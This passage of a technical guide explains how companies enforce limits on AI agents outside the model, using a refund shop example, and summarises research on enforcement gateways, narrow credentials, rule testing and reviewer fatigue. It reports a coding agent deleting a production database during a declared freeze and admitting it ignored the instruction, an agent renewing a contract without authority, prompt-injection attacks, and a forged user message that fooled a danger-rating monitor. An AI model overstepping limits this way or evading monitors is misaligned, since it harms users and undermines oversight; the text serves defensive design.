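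## Enforcing the limits outside the model

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and the agent had acknowledged it. The agent then deleted the production database, the live copy with real records. When Lemkin questioned it, it replied that it had ignored his instruction. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

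The freeze existed only as text in the model's input. The agent's credentials still worked on the live database, and the database carried out a valid command. Replit's remedy doesn't depend on the model, because an agent that can reach only a development copy can't delete the live database, whatever text the model produces.

### Types of control

IMDA prefers structural and rule-based controls to prompts, especially for higher-risk actions, but does not rank those two types against each other. It observes that users write prompts inconsistently, whereas a company can define a system-level control once for everyone. Where a risk is hard to put into fixed rules, IMDA thinks a model-based check can work best. The table applies the four types of control to a code freeze.

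| Type of control | During a code freeze | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The agent has no credentials for the live database | Someone configures the credentials wrongly |
| Rule-based | Software refuses every change to the live database until the freeze ends | The agent finds a route that avoids the software, or the rule omits a command |
| Model-based | A second model reads each command and flags destructive ones | A command misleads the second model |
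| Prompt | The developer tells the agent not to change anything | The agent does it anyway |

### One refund request, step by step

Suppose a customer of the refund shop returns a $120 pair of boots. The agent reads her message and produces a tool call with the only two arguments the shop allows, the order number and the list of returned items. The call goes to the enforcement point, which applies this policy:

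```
REFUSE every call unless a rule below allows it

refund(order, items):
    REFUSE unless the caller is the refund agent,
           with a valid credential for this conversation
    REFUSE unless the order belongs to this customer
    REFUSE unless every item is back and not yet refunded

    amount = price paid for the items   (from the order record)
    card   = card that paid             (from the order record)

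    REFUSE if refunds in the last hour >= 60
    REFUSE if refunds in the last 24 hours + amount > $25,000
    ASK A PERSON if amount > $300
    otherwise ALLOW
```

The request then passes through seven steps.

1. The software checks the caller's identity. The credential attached to the call shows that it came from the refund agent and from this customer's conversation.
2. It checks permission. The policy has a rule for refunds, so the call can proceed. It has no rule for changing a delivery address, so the software would refuse that call.
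3. It checks the arguments against the order record, which shows that the boots are back and that nobody has refunded them. It takes the price and the card from the same record, so the customer's message can't change either.
4. It checks the running totals. The shop has paid 31 refunds in the last hour and $18,400 in the last 24 hours, so this one brings the total to $18,520. The software reserves the $120 in the same operation, as a shared ledger does.
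5. It reaches a verdict. The amount is below $300, so the software allows the refund.
6. It executes the refund. The enforcement point holds the payment system's password and sends the instruction itself, so the agent never sees the password.
7. It writes a log entry with the caller, the arguments, the rule that decided the case and the payment system's reply. It logs refused calls too, because they show the staff what someone tried to do.

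The shop also has to decide what happens if a check breaks, for instance because the software can't read the running total. The cap holds only if the software then refuses the call. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, did the opposite in an experiment on airline bookings and let the call go ahead if a check crashed. That avoids blocking honest customers because of a bug, but it would also let anyone who could crash the check get past it.

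AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells an enforcement point of this kind, a gateway between agents and their tools. Once a customer attaches a policy, the gateway blocks every call that the policy doesn't allow, according to AWS's security blog. Customers write the policy in Cedar, an open-source language for such rules.

### Narrow credentials and isolation

These limits don't work if the agent can reach the payment system some other way. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to give agents short-lived credentials that work for one task and one resource, rather than long-lived or shared passwords, and to keep stored credentials out of the model's input. OpenAI also warns that stopping an agent and revoking its credentials are separate steps. A credential may stay valid after its task ends, and revoking it does not stop work already under way.

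Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, take this furthest by issuing a new credential, or token, for each approved request. Before issuing it, their software checks seven conditions:

- the agent is not in quarantine
- the tool is in the catalogue
- sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, do not come only from untrusted text
- the agent's stated purpose is one the policy permits for that tool
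- the agent's trust score is high enough
- the agent has met the prerequisites
- the new permission does not form a forbidden combination with those it already holds

In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds, covers one payment and requires the agent to already have permission to look up the balance. An agent can delegate a token to another agent, but the second token covers the same action and resource and cannot last longer or allow more calls than the first. The purpose check is the weakest of the seven checks because it relies on the model's own description of its purpose.

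Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, runs its payroll with an agent. According to a case study in IMDA's framework, the human resources director issues a credential before each monthly cycle. The credential lists the employee records the agent may use, limits expense claims and caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. A separate secure processor holds the salaries and account numbers and checks every action. The agent receives only reference codes, so a prompt injection cannot make it leak a salary.

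Isolation restricts the files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. OpenAI notes that the software that runs an agent does not necessarily provide isolation, and that an agent with a command line and open network access can bypass higher-level controls. The refund agent's computer should therefore be able to connect only to the enforcement point and the model.

### Rules that depend on earlier actions

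Some calls are harmful only because of what came before them. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes an agent that looks up a customer's account and then transfers money to a different one. Another agent places a series of orders that are each below the approval threshold but together exceed the budget. A check that evaluates each call separately would allow all of them.

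AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that allow or deny an action based on what an agent has already done in a session. They can require an earlier approval, limit how often an action runs within a period, or keep a running total below a threshold. Customers write them in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar. One example policy in the documentation permits a transfer only if the agent looked up the same account's balance in the same session within the past hour.

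That rule stops an agent from inventing an account number. It would not stop a prompt injection that told the agent to look up the attacker's account first, if the agent had permission to read it. A rule about the customer's own accounts would prevent this attack.

If every customer conversation is a new session, a per-session total restarts at zero for each customer, so 400 conversations could each stay within budget but together exceed the shop's cap. The gateway's separate rate limits cover seconds and minutes, and they count requests, tokens and connection time instead of dollars. The shop would still have to keep its own 24-hour spending total.

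### Attempted and executed harm

An enforcement point can block an agent's action, but it doesn't stop the agent from attempting it. OpenAI illustrates the difference between an attempted action and its completed impact with a coding agent that has to fix a bug. Text in the code tells the agent to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. The agent may try, but the repository's rules block both changes. The agent's permissions also let it propose code but not deploy it, so the attempt wastes time but does no other damage.

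Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, measured the two separately. They gave two small open Qwen2.5 models simulated tools and 13 tasks, such as writing a report or changing an industrial setting, and hid an attacker's instructions in what the models read. Each model faced 156 attacks under each defence. The strictest enforcement software allowed only the tool calls that the user's request needed.

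| | Smaller model (1.5 billion parameters) | Larger model (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted the attack, no defence | 67% | 86% |
| Attempted it, with a warning in the prompt | 65% | 55% |
| Attempted it, with strict enforcement | 64% | 84% |
| Completed it, with strict enforcement | 1.3% | 7.7% |

Enforcement stopped nearly all of the models' attempts to exceed the limits, but it hardly changed what they tried to do. The warning helped the larger model but had no measurable effect on the smaller one, so a company that relied on it would have to retest it with every new model.

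Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that the completion rates were low partly because the enforcement software and the scoring program used the same definition of an authorised call. A company would have to write that definition itself and might get it wrong. The test also used small models and a fixed set of attacks.

### Stronger models and more attacks

Suresh and Gao tested their tokens on larger models and many more attacks. They used AgentDojo, the collection of simulated workplaces that CAISI also used. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 cases that combine one of those tasks with an attack. They also used InjecAgent, which has 1,054 attacks. They wrote a policy for each setting from the descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks, and did not change it after seeing results.

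In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tried to avoid writing rules by hand. Their program, also called NOMOS, turns a company's written policy into checks. A language model proposes the rules once, before the agent starts work, and no model takes part in enforcing them. The researchers ran 288 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

| System and test | Agent's model | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Fall in ordinary tasks completed |
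|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentCap, AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| AgentCap, InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| AgentCap, InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |
| NOMOS, AgentDojo banking | Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% | 0% | 8.3 points |

The zeros are impressive, but Suresh and Gao ran each test only once and don't report testing against an attacker who studied their rules and looked for a gap. They also knew the ordinary tasks when they wrote their policies, so a policy for real customers would probably block more legitimate requests. The banking test had only 16 ordinary tasks, so the loss from NOMOS there is uncertain and could be anywhere from zero to 21 points.

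### Turning a written policy into rules

NOMOS also shows why companies should check the rules a language model proposes before enforcing them. In one case, the model turned the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a proposed rule that blocked every tool until the user had been authenticated. The blocked tools included the two that perform authentication, so no customer could have been authenticated. Another rule would have required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight's status.

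Yu and colleagues found that ordinary software could catch such errors by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments. The software repaired or rejected 37 percent of the proposed rules for an airline and 13 percent of those for a retailer. This check doesn't show whether a rule that works is the right one, so they also ran the rules on records of the agent's past work and looked for any that would have refused successful calls. In the setting they used for development, one rule would have refused 95.9 percent of the successful calls. The refund shop could run the same test on last month's refunds before it switches on a new policy.

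They then tested the finished rules on τ²-bench, in which simulated customers ask an agent to change bookings or orders. Without enforcement, 234 of the 353 changes the agent made for the airline broke the written policy, compared with 3 of 116 with enforcement. The number of permitted changes fell only from 119 to 113. In the retail tests, enforcement reduced the share of forbidden changes from 30.8 to 6.9 percent. The airline result depends on how strictly one reads the rule on confirmations. If a customer can confirm several changes at once, the agent without enforcement broke the policy in 36.8 percent of its changes instead of 66.3 percent.

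### Checks that raised task success

Reddy and colleagues found that safety checks made an agent more useful in the airline part of τ²-bench, contrary to what people usually expect. The airline tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. In 78 percent of the failures they observed, the booking ended up wrong and no tool reported an error, so neither the agent nor a person reading its messages would have had any warning.

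The researchers wrote four checks that read the booking before each change. One blocks a cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken make the booking eligible. They ran 50 tasks five times each with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. With the checks, the success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, and the share of tasks that succeeded all five times rose from 8 to 26 percent. A repeat with 15 new runs of each task gave almost the same gain in the success rate. Most of the improvement came on tasks where a check blocked something, which suggests that the checks caused it.

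The agent did better because it can't restore a booking it has wrongly cancelled, but it can look for another solution when a check refuses the cancellation and gives a reason. Part of the gain may therefore come from the explanation rather than the block. The gain also depends on the tools. In the retail part of the benchmark, where the tools already refuse most forbidden requests, the success rate was 62.5 percent without the added checks and 57.8 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

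The four checks varied widely in accuracy. The cancellation check blocked 161 calls, all correctly, while the baggage check blocked 42 calls, 40 of them wrongly. A company that looked only at the overall success rate would have kept both.

GPT-5.2, a stronger model, still attempted forbidden changes, and its success rate rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent with the checks. Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test, so the true gain could be close to zero.

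### Incomplete policies

Enforcement software blocks only what its rules describe. In the AgentCap tests, some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o used an argument that the policy didn't protect, or a field that nobody had marked as untrusted. Suresh and Gao correctly class these as gaps in the policy, since the software enforced the policy as written. But a customer who loses money through such a gap is harmed as much as if the software had failed.

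Even a rule that covers the right tool may be too simple to stop harmful calls. Aljumaily and colleagues wrote 33 variants of harmful calls, for example with a second recipient added to an e-mail or a number written as text. A list of permitted tools let 27 through, simple checks on the arguments let 18 through, more careful checks let 6 through, and rules that allowed only what the task required let 1 through.

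People who write both the rules and the tests also tend to overlook the same things in each. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) tested software that checks a coding agent's file changes, first using cases he had prepared himself. After he repaired some gaps, the software stopped all 87 harmful changes. He then had a model from another company write new cases without seeing the software, and 35 of the 79 harmful changes got through. Excluding cases that the software was never meant to catch, and two caused by a fault in the test, 16 of 62 got through, or about a quarter.

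### Harmful acts that satisfy every rule

An agent can also do harm without breaking any rule. In the banking test, NOMOS blocked every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of the 288 attacks, the agent sent the injected payment to someone the customer had paid before, which the policy allows. In every attack that got past the strict enforcement in Aljumaily's test, the agent wrote a false statement into a report it had permission to write.

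In an OpenAI example that involves no attacker, an agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and renews it. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but nobody authorised it to sign a contract. At the refund shop, a customer might return a box with a brick in it. If the warehouse scans the box without opening it, every line of the policy allows the refund.

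More detailed rules can't fix this, because the harm depends on facts the software doesn't have. The numerical limits still apply, so the shop can lose at most $300 on the brick unless a person approves more, and at most $25,000 in a day on a thousand bricks.

### Lost usefulness

Rules about where information came from cause much of the lost usefulness. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to pay a bill, and the payee's account number appears only in the bill. An attacker could forge a bill, so NOMOS refuses the payment whether or not the bill is genuine. The refund shop avoids this problem because it already has the customer's card on record. A company that pays new suppliers every week has no account on record for them, so it would need a person to confirm each one.

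Enforcement can also make a weak agent more useful. In Aljumaily's test, the smaller model without a defence completed 50 percent of its ordinary tasks and took unauthorised actions of its own accord in 40 percent. Strict enforcement stopped those actions, and the model completed 71 percent. The larger model completed 99 percent with or without enforcement.

### When a model has to judge

The refund agent also sends e-mails, and the shop can't write a rule that recognises every promise it would have to honour. This is the strongest case for model-based checks, because a second model that reads each draft could catch a promise to post a cheque, however it was worded.

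Aljumaily's experiment gives some support for it. The larger model attempted none of the 156 attacks when its defences included marks around untrusted text and a detector that looked for hidden instructions. Those attacks included the false reports, which strict enforcement alone could not stop. But the smaller model's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 71 percent to 44 percent when the detector was added to strict enforcement. The detector was the same language model as the agent, and nobody tried to design an attack against the detector.

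An attacker who does try may well succeed. Zabolotnii cites a research project in which a model rated each tool call for danger and software held any call that scored at least 3 out of 10. The researchers forged a message from the user, which lowered the average score of one harmful action from 8.1 to 3.7. In 12 of 30 runs, the score fell below 3 and the action went ahead.

Model-based checks are also slower. Yu and colleagues rebuilt a system in which a language model reads the whole conversation before each change, and it made the airline simulations take 74 percent longer on average. Their own rules take microseconds.

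How a company combines the checks matters more than how good the second model is. Zabolotnii describes a software vendor's example that adds up three weighted probabilities and quarantines a message when the total reaches 0.6. A message that is 85 percent likely to be asking for a password scores only 0.38 on that probability alone and gets through. He proposes that a single failed check should block the action however good the other scores are, and that a model's confidence may reduce an agent's freedom but never increase it. If the shop follows this, the second model can block an e-mail or a refund but can't approve one that the policy forbids, so its mistakes can't make the worst case any worse.

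### What happens at a limit

The enforcement point can refuse an action, ask a person or put the system in a safe state. Refusal is the simplest option and works well when the agent can do something else, but the agent may keep trying. In one of the airline tasks, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five times. A step limit would at least have stopped it.

Suresh and Gao's trust score moves an agent to a safe state gradually. The score starts at 0.8 and drops by 30 percent with each refused or abnormal call, to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27. After the second such call, the agent can no longer change anything, and after the third it goes into quarantine. This prevents an agent from searching for a gap indefinitely. But someone who can't steal the shop's money could still shut down its refunds by tricking the agent into three forbidden calls.

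Zabolotnii uses a medication order to show how the three responses fit together. The patient's medication list is out of date, so the software blocks the order an agent is preparing and has the agent fetch a current list. The order then needs approval from a qualified clinician who is free to answer before a deadline. If nobody is, the software holds or cancels the order, and never treats silence as consent. IMDA likewise recommends that software refuse by default when it cannot reach a supervisor.

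The approval applies only to the version the clinician saw. If the medication list or the dose changes afterwards, she has to approve the order again. Similarly, a manager's approval of a $400 refund should lapse if the agent adds another item.

Zabolotnii invented the medication example and did not test it in a clinic. He acknowledges that blocking an action can itself do harm, for instance by delaying care. Delaying a medication order can be more harmful than delaying a refund, because the patient may need the medicine that night, so someone has to be responsible for a held order.

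### Reviewer fatigue

Asking a person for approval works only while that person pays attention. IMDA suggests watching for reviewers who almost never reject a request, since they may be approving everything, and for reviewers who answer very quickly, since they may not be reading. Neither sign is conclusive, because a good agent's reviewers also have little to reject. The shop could test whether its reviewers are paying attention by mixing in a few requests it knows are wrong.

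Tencent tries to limit how often its coding agent, another of IMDA's case studies, asks for approval. The agent can read files without approval. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, and approval of a command can be permanent. The agent explains complicated commands in plain language, and software requires new approval if a previously approved command looks suspicious. Permanent approvals save users a lot of clicking, but the company then depends on that software to detect when a familiar command has become dangerous.

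Aljumaily and colleagues simulated an attacker who tires a reviewer with repeated requests. The simulated reviewer catches 90 percent of harmful requests at first, and this rate falls by 7 percent of its current value with each request. At that rate, an attacker who makes five requests in a row has a 71 percent chance of getting at least one through, even before counting fatigue from ordinary work. With a reviewer but no enforcement software, an agent under an attacker's full control carried out a severe action in every simulated episode. Without any reviewer fatigue, it still did so in 93 percent of episodes, because there was no limit on how many requests it could make.

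They then added an approval budget, which limits how many requests an agent can send to the reviewer in one episode. Once the agent reaches the limit, the software automatically refuses further requests.

| Requests allowed per episode | Episodes with a severe action, reviewer only |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 4 | 73% |
| 8 | 98% |
| No limit | 100% |

When strict enforcement screened actions before the reviewer saw them, no severe action got through at any setting. The reviewer then had to catch harmful actions that broke no rule. Average harm, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell from 0.69 to 0.26 when the reviewer also saw less serious actions that followed untrusted text. All of these figures come from assumptions about how people behave, and no real reviewer took part. They support limiting the number of approval requests, but they are not reliable enough to determine the exact limit.

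The extra review would also add a lot of work for the refund shop. In the simulation it produced 0.57 requests per ordinary task. At 400 refunds a day and two minutes per check, that is more than seven and a half hours of work a day. The real figure could be higher, because every refund begins with a message from a customer, which is untrusted text. The shop would do better to keep sending staff only the four or so refunds above $300, and to let the agent ask at most once or twice in any conversation.

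## Testing that the limits hold

The refund shop now has a written policy and software that should apply it. The software might pay a refund the policy forbids, or the policy itself might allow too much. The shop needs separate tests for these problems, because comparing the software with the policy can't reveal a mistake in the policy.

### Boundary and failure tests

To test the software, the shop's testers should send requests straight to the enforcement point instead of asking the agent to make them. If the agent declines to request a forbidden refund, the testers can't tell whether the software would have blocked it. They should also check the payment system's test account, since a "refused" message doesn't prove that no money moved.

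| Test | Correct result under the shop's policy |
|---|---|
| Refunds of $299.99, $300 and $300.01 | The software pays the first two and sends the third to a person |
| The 60th and 61st refunds in an hour | It pays the 60th and refuses the 61st |
| Two $150 refunds at the same instant, with $24,800 already paid in the last 24 hours | It pays exactly one |
| A $450 order returned as three $150 items, with one request for each | It pays all three without asking anyone |
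| A $100 refund just after midnight, with $24,950 paid since 6 p.m. | It refuses |
| The policy service stops, answers too late or sends an unreadable answer | It refuses every refund |

Testers should repeat the simultaneous-refund test many times, because the fault it is designed to detect may appear only when two requests arrive within a few milliseconds of each other. They can make the fault easier to trigger by adding a pause between when the software checks the total and when it reserves the money. They should also repeat the midnight test for the night when the clocks go back, since software that uses local time may miscount the extra hour.

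Each test of a refusal needs a matching request that the software should allow. Otherwise, a test system misconfigured so that it can't pay any refunds would pass every test, because it would block every forbidden refund.

Permissions need boundary tests too. In a case study published by IMDA, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested whether an agent at a property company, City Developments Limited, kept data within the right departments. Testers logged in to accounts with restricted access and asked increasingly indirect questions about data those accounts weren't allowed to see. They compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts, which would help them recognise a leaked figure. The tests covered seven accounts and four kinds of data. The refund shop could run a similar test by logging in as one customer and asking about another customer's order.

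### A time limit that nothing enforced

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a limit missing from its own software, which lets an agent attempt a task repeatedly until a separate check accepts the work or the budget runs out. The software comes with 69 example tasks, each with a file that states its limits, including a maximum running time.

The program validated the time limit, displayed it before each run and recorded it afterwards. But it checked the time only between attempts, so an attempt could run past the limit. One task with a limit of 120 seconds ran for more than 300 and stopped only because another part of the program had its own default limit.

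This fault had hidden another one. Of the 69 tasks, 65 allowed 60 seconds in total for up to ten attempts. The demonstration agent used in the tests needed about 0.4 seconds per attempt, so it never came near the limit. Real agents from four providers took a median of 48 seconds per attempt. At that median, many first attempts would have fitted within the limit, but there would rarely have been time for a second. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude instead that no real attempt would have fitted. The refund shop would make the same testing mistake if it tested its $25,000 cap with twenty refunds of $10, a total of $200.

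### Deleting a check to see what fails

The time limit went unenforced for so long because no test depended on it. Bhardwaj and colleagues now ask, for every limit, which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it. When they deleted the repaired time check, a task with a two-second limit ran for 60.1 seconds and the test failed.

They also looked at three safeguards in the part of the program that coordinates several tasks, and found a test for only one. When they deleted one of the others, the program ran forever, so the test neither passed nor failed. A deletion test therefore needs its own time limit, and testers should record timeouts separately from passes and failures.

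The shop's policy has seven rules that refuse or escalate a request. On a copy of the system, the testers can delete one rule at a time and rerun the tests. Without the $25,000 cap, the software would pay both simultaneous refunds, and the test for that case would fail. But no test in the table would fail if they deleted any of the rules on credentials, order ownership, returned items or unlisted tools, so the table needs at least four more tests.

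A test can also check for the wrong result. Bhardwaj's program reserves part of the running time for the agent to write a handover note, and this reserve must be less than half of the total. The code allowed exactly half whenever the total was an even number of seconds. Whoever wrote one of the tests had taken the expected result from the code, so the test confirmed that a 60-second task had a 30-second reserve, which the rule forbids. A referee found the error by trying a range of totals. The shop's testers should take their expected results from the policy and try many amounts.

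Some tests pass because they have nothing to check. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 14 tests that examined every item in a list without first confirming that the list had any items. Three of these were security tests, which still passed when the program had no tools. At the shop, a test that every refund above $300 has an approval would pass on a log with no such refunds.

Deletion shows whether the tests would notice the loss of an existing rule. It can't reveal a rule that nobody wrote.

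### What a bound calculated before a run proves

Bhardwaj and colleagues also prove limits that an operator can calculate before a run starts. Suppose a job consists of several tasks, task v may take up to mᵥ attempts, and the program may send work back for repair up to R times. Then

total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × (sum of all mᵥ).

Three tasks with ten attempts each can take at most 30 attempts in the first pass and 30 in each of two repair rounds, or 90 in total. The limit on repair rounds, R, must apply to the whole job, because otherwise work could pass back and forth between two tasks indefinitely.

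A task's time limit caps the agent's total working time, but the whole run can take longer because the program lets a final check finish. In the published version, that check can take as long as the limit, so a task with a ten-minute limit can run for up to 20 minutes.

The attempt limit held in a small test. The agent repaired one faulty record per attempt and could make up to ten attempts. With 12 or 16 faulty records, it stopped after ten. The number of attempts matched the prediction at all nine workloads.

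These proofs are called spending bounds, but they cover attempts and time, not dollars. One attempt can cost far more than another, and a token budget is optional. The proofs also don't limit what an agent does during an attempt, so a refund agent could pay $45,000 to the wrong person in the first of its ten attempts.

The bounds also don't show that the agent achieves anything. In one of Bhardwaj's runs, a configuration fault prevented the agent from starting, yet the log recorded four failed attempts by the agent. The calculation assumes that every attempt and check eventually ends and that the job isn't waiting for a person.

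A proof can also describe something the software doesn't do. Bhardwaj and colleagues proved that anyone could detect tampering with their log, but later discovered that for four releases the program hadn't written the linked entries the proof relied on.

### A policy written from the answer key

The split refund in the first table passes its test because the software follows the policy, but the shop has still paid $450 without the approval it wanted for large refunds. The limit suggested earlier, $300 per customer per week, would have sent the third request to a person. Testing the software against the policy can't reveal such gaps, so the shop also has to check the policy against something else.

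Suppose testers label 60 requests as safe or unsafe, then write a policy that refuses only those labelled unsafe. Software that applies the policy correctly will score 100 percent on those requests, even if some labels are wrong. Testers also can't tell from the score how the policy would treat any other request.

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a chain of four agents that worked on a database of e-mail records. One agent reviewed each request, and ordinary software then checked the approved action before it ran. The test had 36 safe tasks and 24 unsafe ones.

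In one attack, Safin and colleagues replaced the reviewer with a program that forged approvals. The software check blocked every unsafe action, all of which went ahead without it. But the check's policy copied the labels used for scoring, so, as they acknowledge, the result shows only that the software enforced the policy it was given.

They then wrote a second policy without using the labels. It listed the data each kind of action could touch and refused everything else. It agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks and again let no unsafe action through. They also confirmed that the second policy didn't rely on the first by altering the first policy's verdicts and checking that the second's stayed the same.

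This is better evidence, but the same group wrote the tasks and both policies, so all three may share blind spots, as Zabolotnii's rules and tests did.

A second attack provides no evidence about the policy, because no unsafe action reached it. The researchers hid a forged approval in a document, but the reviewer rejected every unsafe task even with the software check switched off.

Safin and colleagues also removed parts of their software to see which one stopped unsafe actions. They assumed that the attacker had the key used to digitally sign approvals. The signature check alone stopped none of the unsafe actions, while the policy check alone stopped all of them. They ran this comparison once for each of the 60 tasks.

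The refund shop could ask someone who hasn't seen the policy, such as an outside auditor, to decide a hundred past requests and a few invented ones. Each disagreement between the auditor and the software would mean that one of them had made a mistake. An auditor who knew that the shop wanted a person to approve large refunds would probably object to the $450 split.

### Testing at the edge of intended conditions

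The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Envelope Testing* describes a way to find where a limit should be. Testers start with the conditions a system was designed for, make them harder until they reach or pass the boundary, and measure how performance declines. They use the point at which operation becomes unsafe to help set the limit and a safety margin. One suggested use is to test a trading algorithm in extreme markets and check that its shutdown procedure works.

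The refund shop could test its agent on returns with more and more items. If the agent makes mistakes in 1 percent of returns with five items, 2 percent with ten and 15 percent with twenty, the shop might add a condition that sends any return of more than ten items to staff. The shop could also test the agent with more requests. If 90 valid requests an hour arrived after a sale, the limit of 60 would turn away a third of them, so the shop might queue the excess requests instead.

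The test can produce the 2 percent figure, but the shop has to decide whether it is acceptable. The Alan Turing Institute also warns that testers may miss important boundary conditions and that results may not apply to untested situations. Changing one condition at a time would miss harmful combinations, such as a long return with a badly translated message.

### No failures in 300 trials

The enforcement software should return the same result whenever the request and running totals are the same. One test refund of $300.01 is therefore more useful than 300 ordinary refunds, of which only about three would exceed $300. An agent's behaviour varies, so testing it requires repeated trials and statistics.

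Suppose the agent completes 300 independent trials without requesting a refund it shouldn't. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01, or 1 percent.

If n trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the true failure rate is roughly 3/n. If the true rate were higher than this bound, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time.

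At 400 requests a day, the shop would need about 437,000 trials without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the agent fails at most once a year.

The bound also depends on counting the right trials. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested whether their checks would accept defective work, and at first they counted all 271 test cases. But 62 of these contained correct work, which a check can't wrongly accept. Counting only the 209 defective cases raised the upper bound from 1.4 to 1.8 percent. (They use a slightly different formula, which gives 1.3 percent for 300 trials.) In an earlier round, 84 of 233 cases received no verdict and were left out of the count, which made the results look perfect.

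Repeating the same tasks adds less information than testing new ones. Safin and colleagues ran 60 tasks three times and based their uncertainty ranges on the three repetitions, because the 180 trials were not independent. The range for the share of safe tasks wrongly blocked was 28 to 70 percent. They found no unsafe actions across 24 different unsafe tasks. Even if those were a random sample of real tasks, the upper bound on the rate of unsafe actions would be about 12 percent.

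Similarly, suppose the shop's 300 trials were 60 requests, each run five times. If the agent always handled a given request the same way, the shop would effectively have 60 trials, and the bound would be 4.9 percent.

### Attackers and later changes

A bound on the failure rate estimated from random requests does not hold against an attacker, who chooses which requests to send. Suppose the agent mishandles every request of one kind, and that kind makes up one in 10,000 requests. A test of 300 random requests has a 97 percent chance of missing the problem. A fraudster who finds it can send only that kind of request and succeed every time.

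Bhardwaj and colleagues showed how much the choice of tests matters. Their repaired checks accepted none of 171 pieces of work that a program had damaged by emptying whole files or replacing their contents with filler. This put an upper bound of 2.2 percent on the acceptance rate for that kind of damage. Without changing the checks, the researchers then tried damage that kept a document's structure but removed its substance, such as a contract with clause headings and nothing beneath them. The checks accepted 14 of these 60 pieces, or 23 percent, even though no attacker was involved.

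Safin and colleagues likewise caution against relying on a model-based filter they built to remove forged approvals. It correctly classified 60 clean cases and 60 attacked ones, but the forgeries were conspicuous, and an adaptive attacker could write subtler ones.

A change to the system can invalidate an old test result even without an attacker. Suppose the policy expresses the $300 limit as 30,000 cents, and an update to the payment system starts supplying amounts in dollars. The agent could then pay $30,000 without approval, and the $25,000 daily cap would become $2.5 million. Ordinary refunds would still go through, so nobody might notice. The opposite mistake would send nearly every refund to staff, who would quickly notice. Bhardwaj and colleagues expect silent failures to be more common than obvious ones as systems change, but they haven't measured this.

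### When to test again

IMDA recommends deciding in advance which changes trigger a review, such as new models, modified tools, changes in the business, unusual behaviour and new regulations. For the refund shop, these would be the main triggers:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Model | The agent's behaviour, including its resistance to the red team's attacks |
| Tool | The list of possible losses, and every boundary and failure test that involves the tool |
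| Permission | Whether the agent can now reach money or data without going through the enforcement point |
| Policy | All the boundary tests, a deletion test for each changed rule, and a replay of last month's refunds |
| Workload | The rate limit, the daily cap, the share of wrong refunds the shop recovers, and the tests at the edge of intended conditions |

IMDA suggests a light review for small prompt changes and a full review for a new model or more autonomy. For an operating envelope, new tools and permissions deserve at least as much attention as a new model, because they can increase the largest possible loss.

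Bhardwaj and colleagues run their collected test cases automatically whenever someone changes the code, so an old fault can't return unnoticed. But these tests can miss similar faults elsewhere. The team had repaired a check that accepted headings with no text beneath them, but three other checks had the same fault, and the original tests couldn't detect it. If the shop finds that its refund tool miscounts simultaneous requests, it should test the store credit tool for the same problem.

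### Records an outsider can check

An insurer or auditor can't judge much from a statement that all tests passed. The shop should keep:

- the exact versions of the model, tools, permissions and policy it tested
- each test and its expected result, with who wrote it and whether that person had seen the policy
- how many tests it planned, how many ran and how many gave no verdict
- what access the red team had and how many attempts it made
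- every failure and repair, and the results of new tests after the repair
- a log of the calls, including those the software refused

IMDA advises organisations to make sure nobody can delete the record of a failure. In Bhardwaj's log, each entry includes a hash, a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters an earlier entry, the codes no longer match. The hashes don't protect the last entry, because no entry follows it, and anyone who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate every code. So the shop should send the latest code to someone outside its control at the end of each test. To detect missing entries, that person also needs a separate count of the attempts.

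The shop must remove card numbers and other private details before it writes an entry, because removing them later would break the chain.

An intact chain shows that nobody has altered the record, but the entries could have been false from the start. Bhardwaj's log recorded which check had decided each case, but the program got the check's name from the check itself, which could have given a false one. At the shop, the enforcement point should write each entry from its own data, not from the agent's account of what happened.

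## Transaction limits in trading and payments

Since 2011, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required US stockbrokers to run automatic checks on orders before they reach an exchange. The requirement is in Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. People have only recently begun to let AI agents pay for things, and companies are still working out the equivalent checks.

### What a broker must check

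The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applies to firms that trade directly on an exchange or similar system, and to firms that let customers trade through them. A customer's program may send orders under the broker's identifier, so the broker has to control orders it didn't create.

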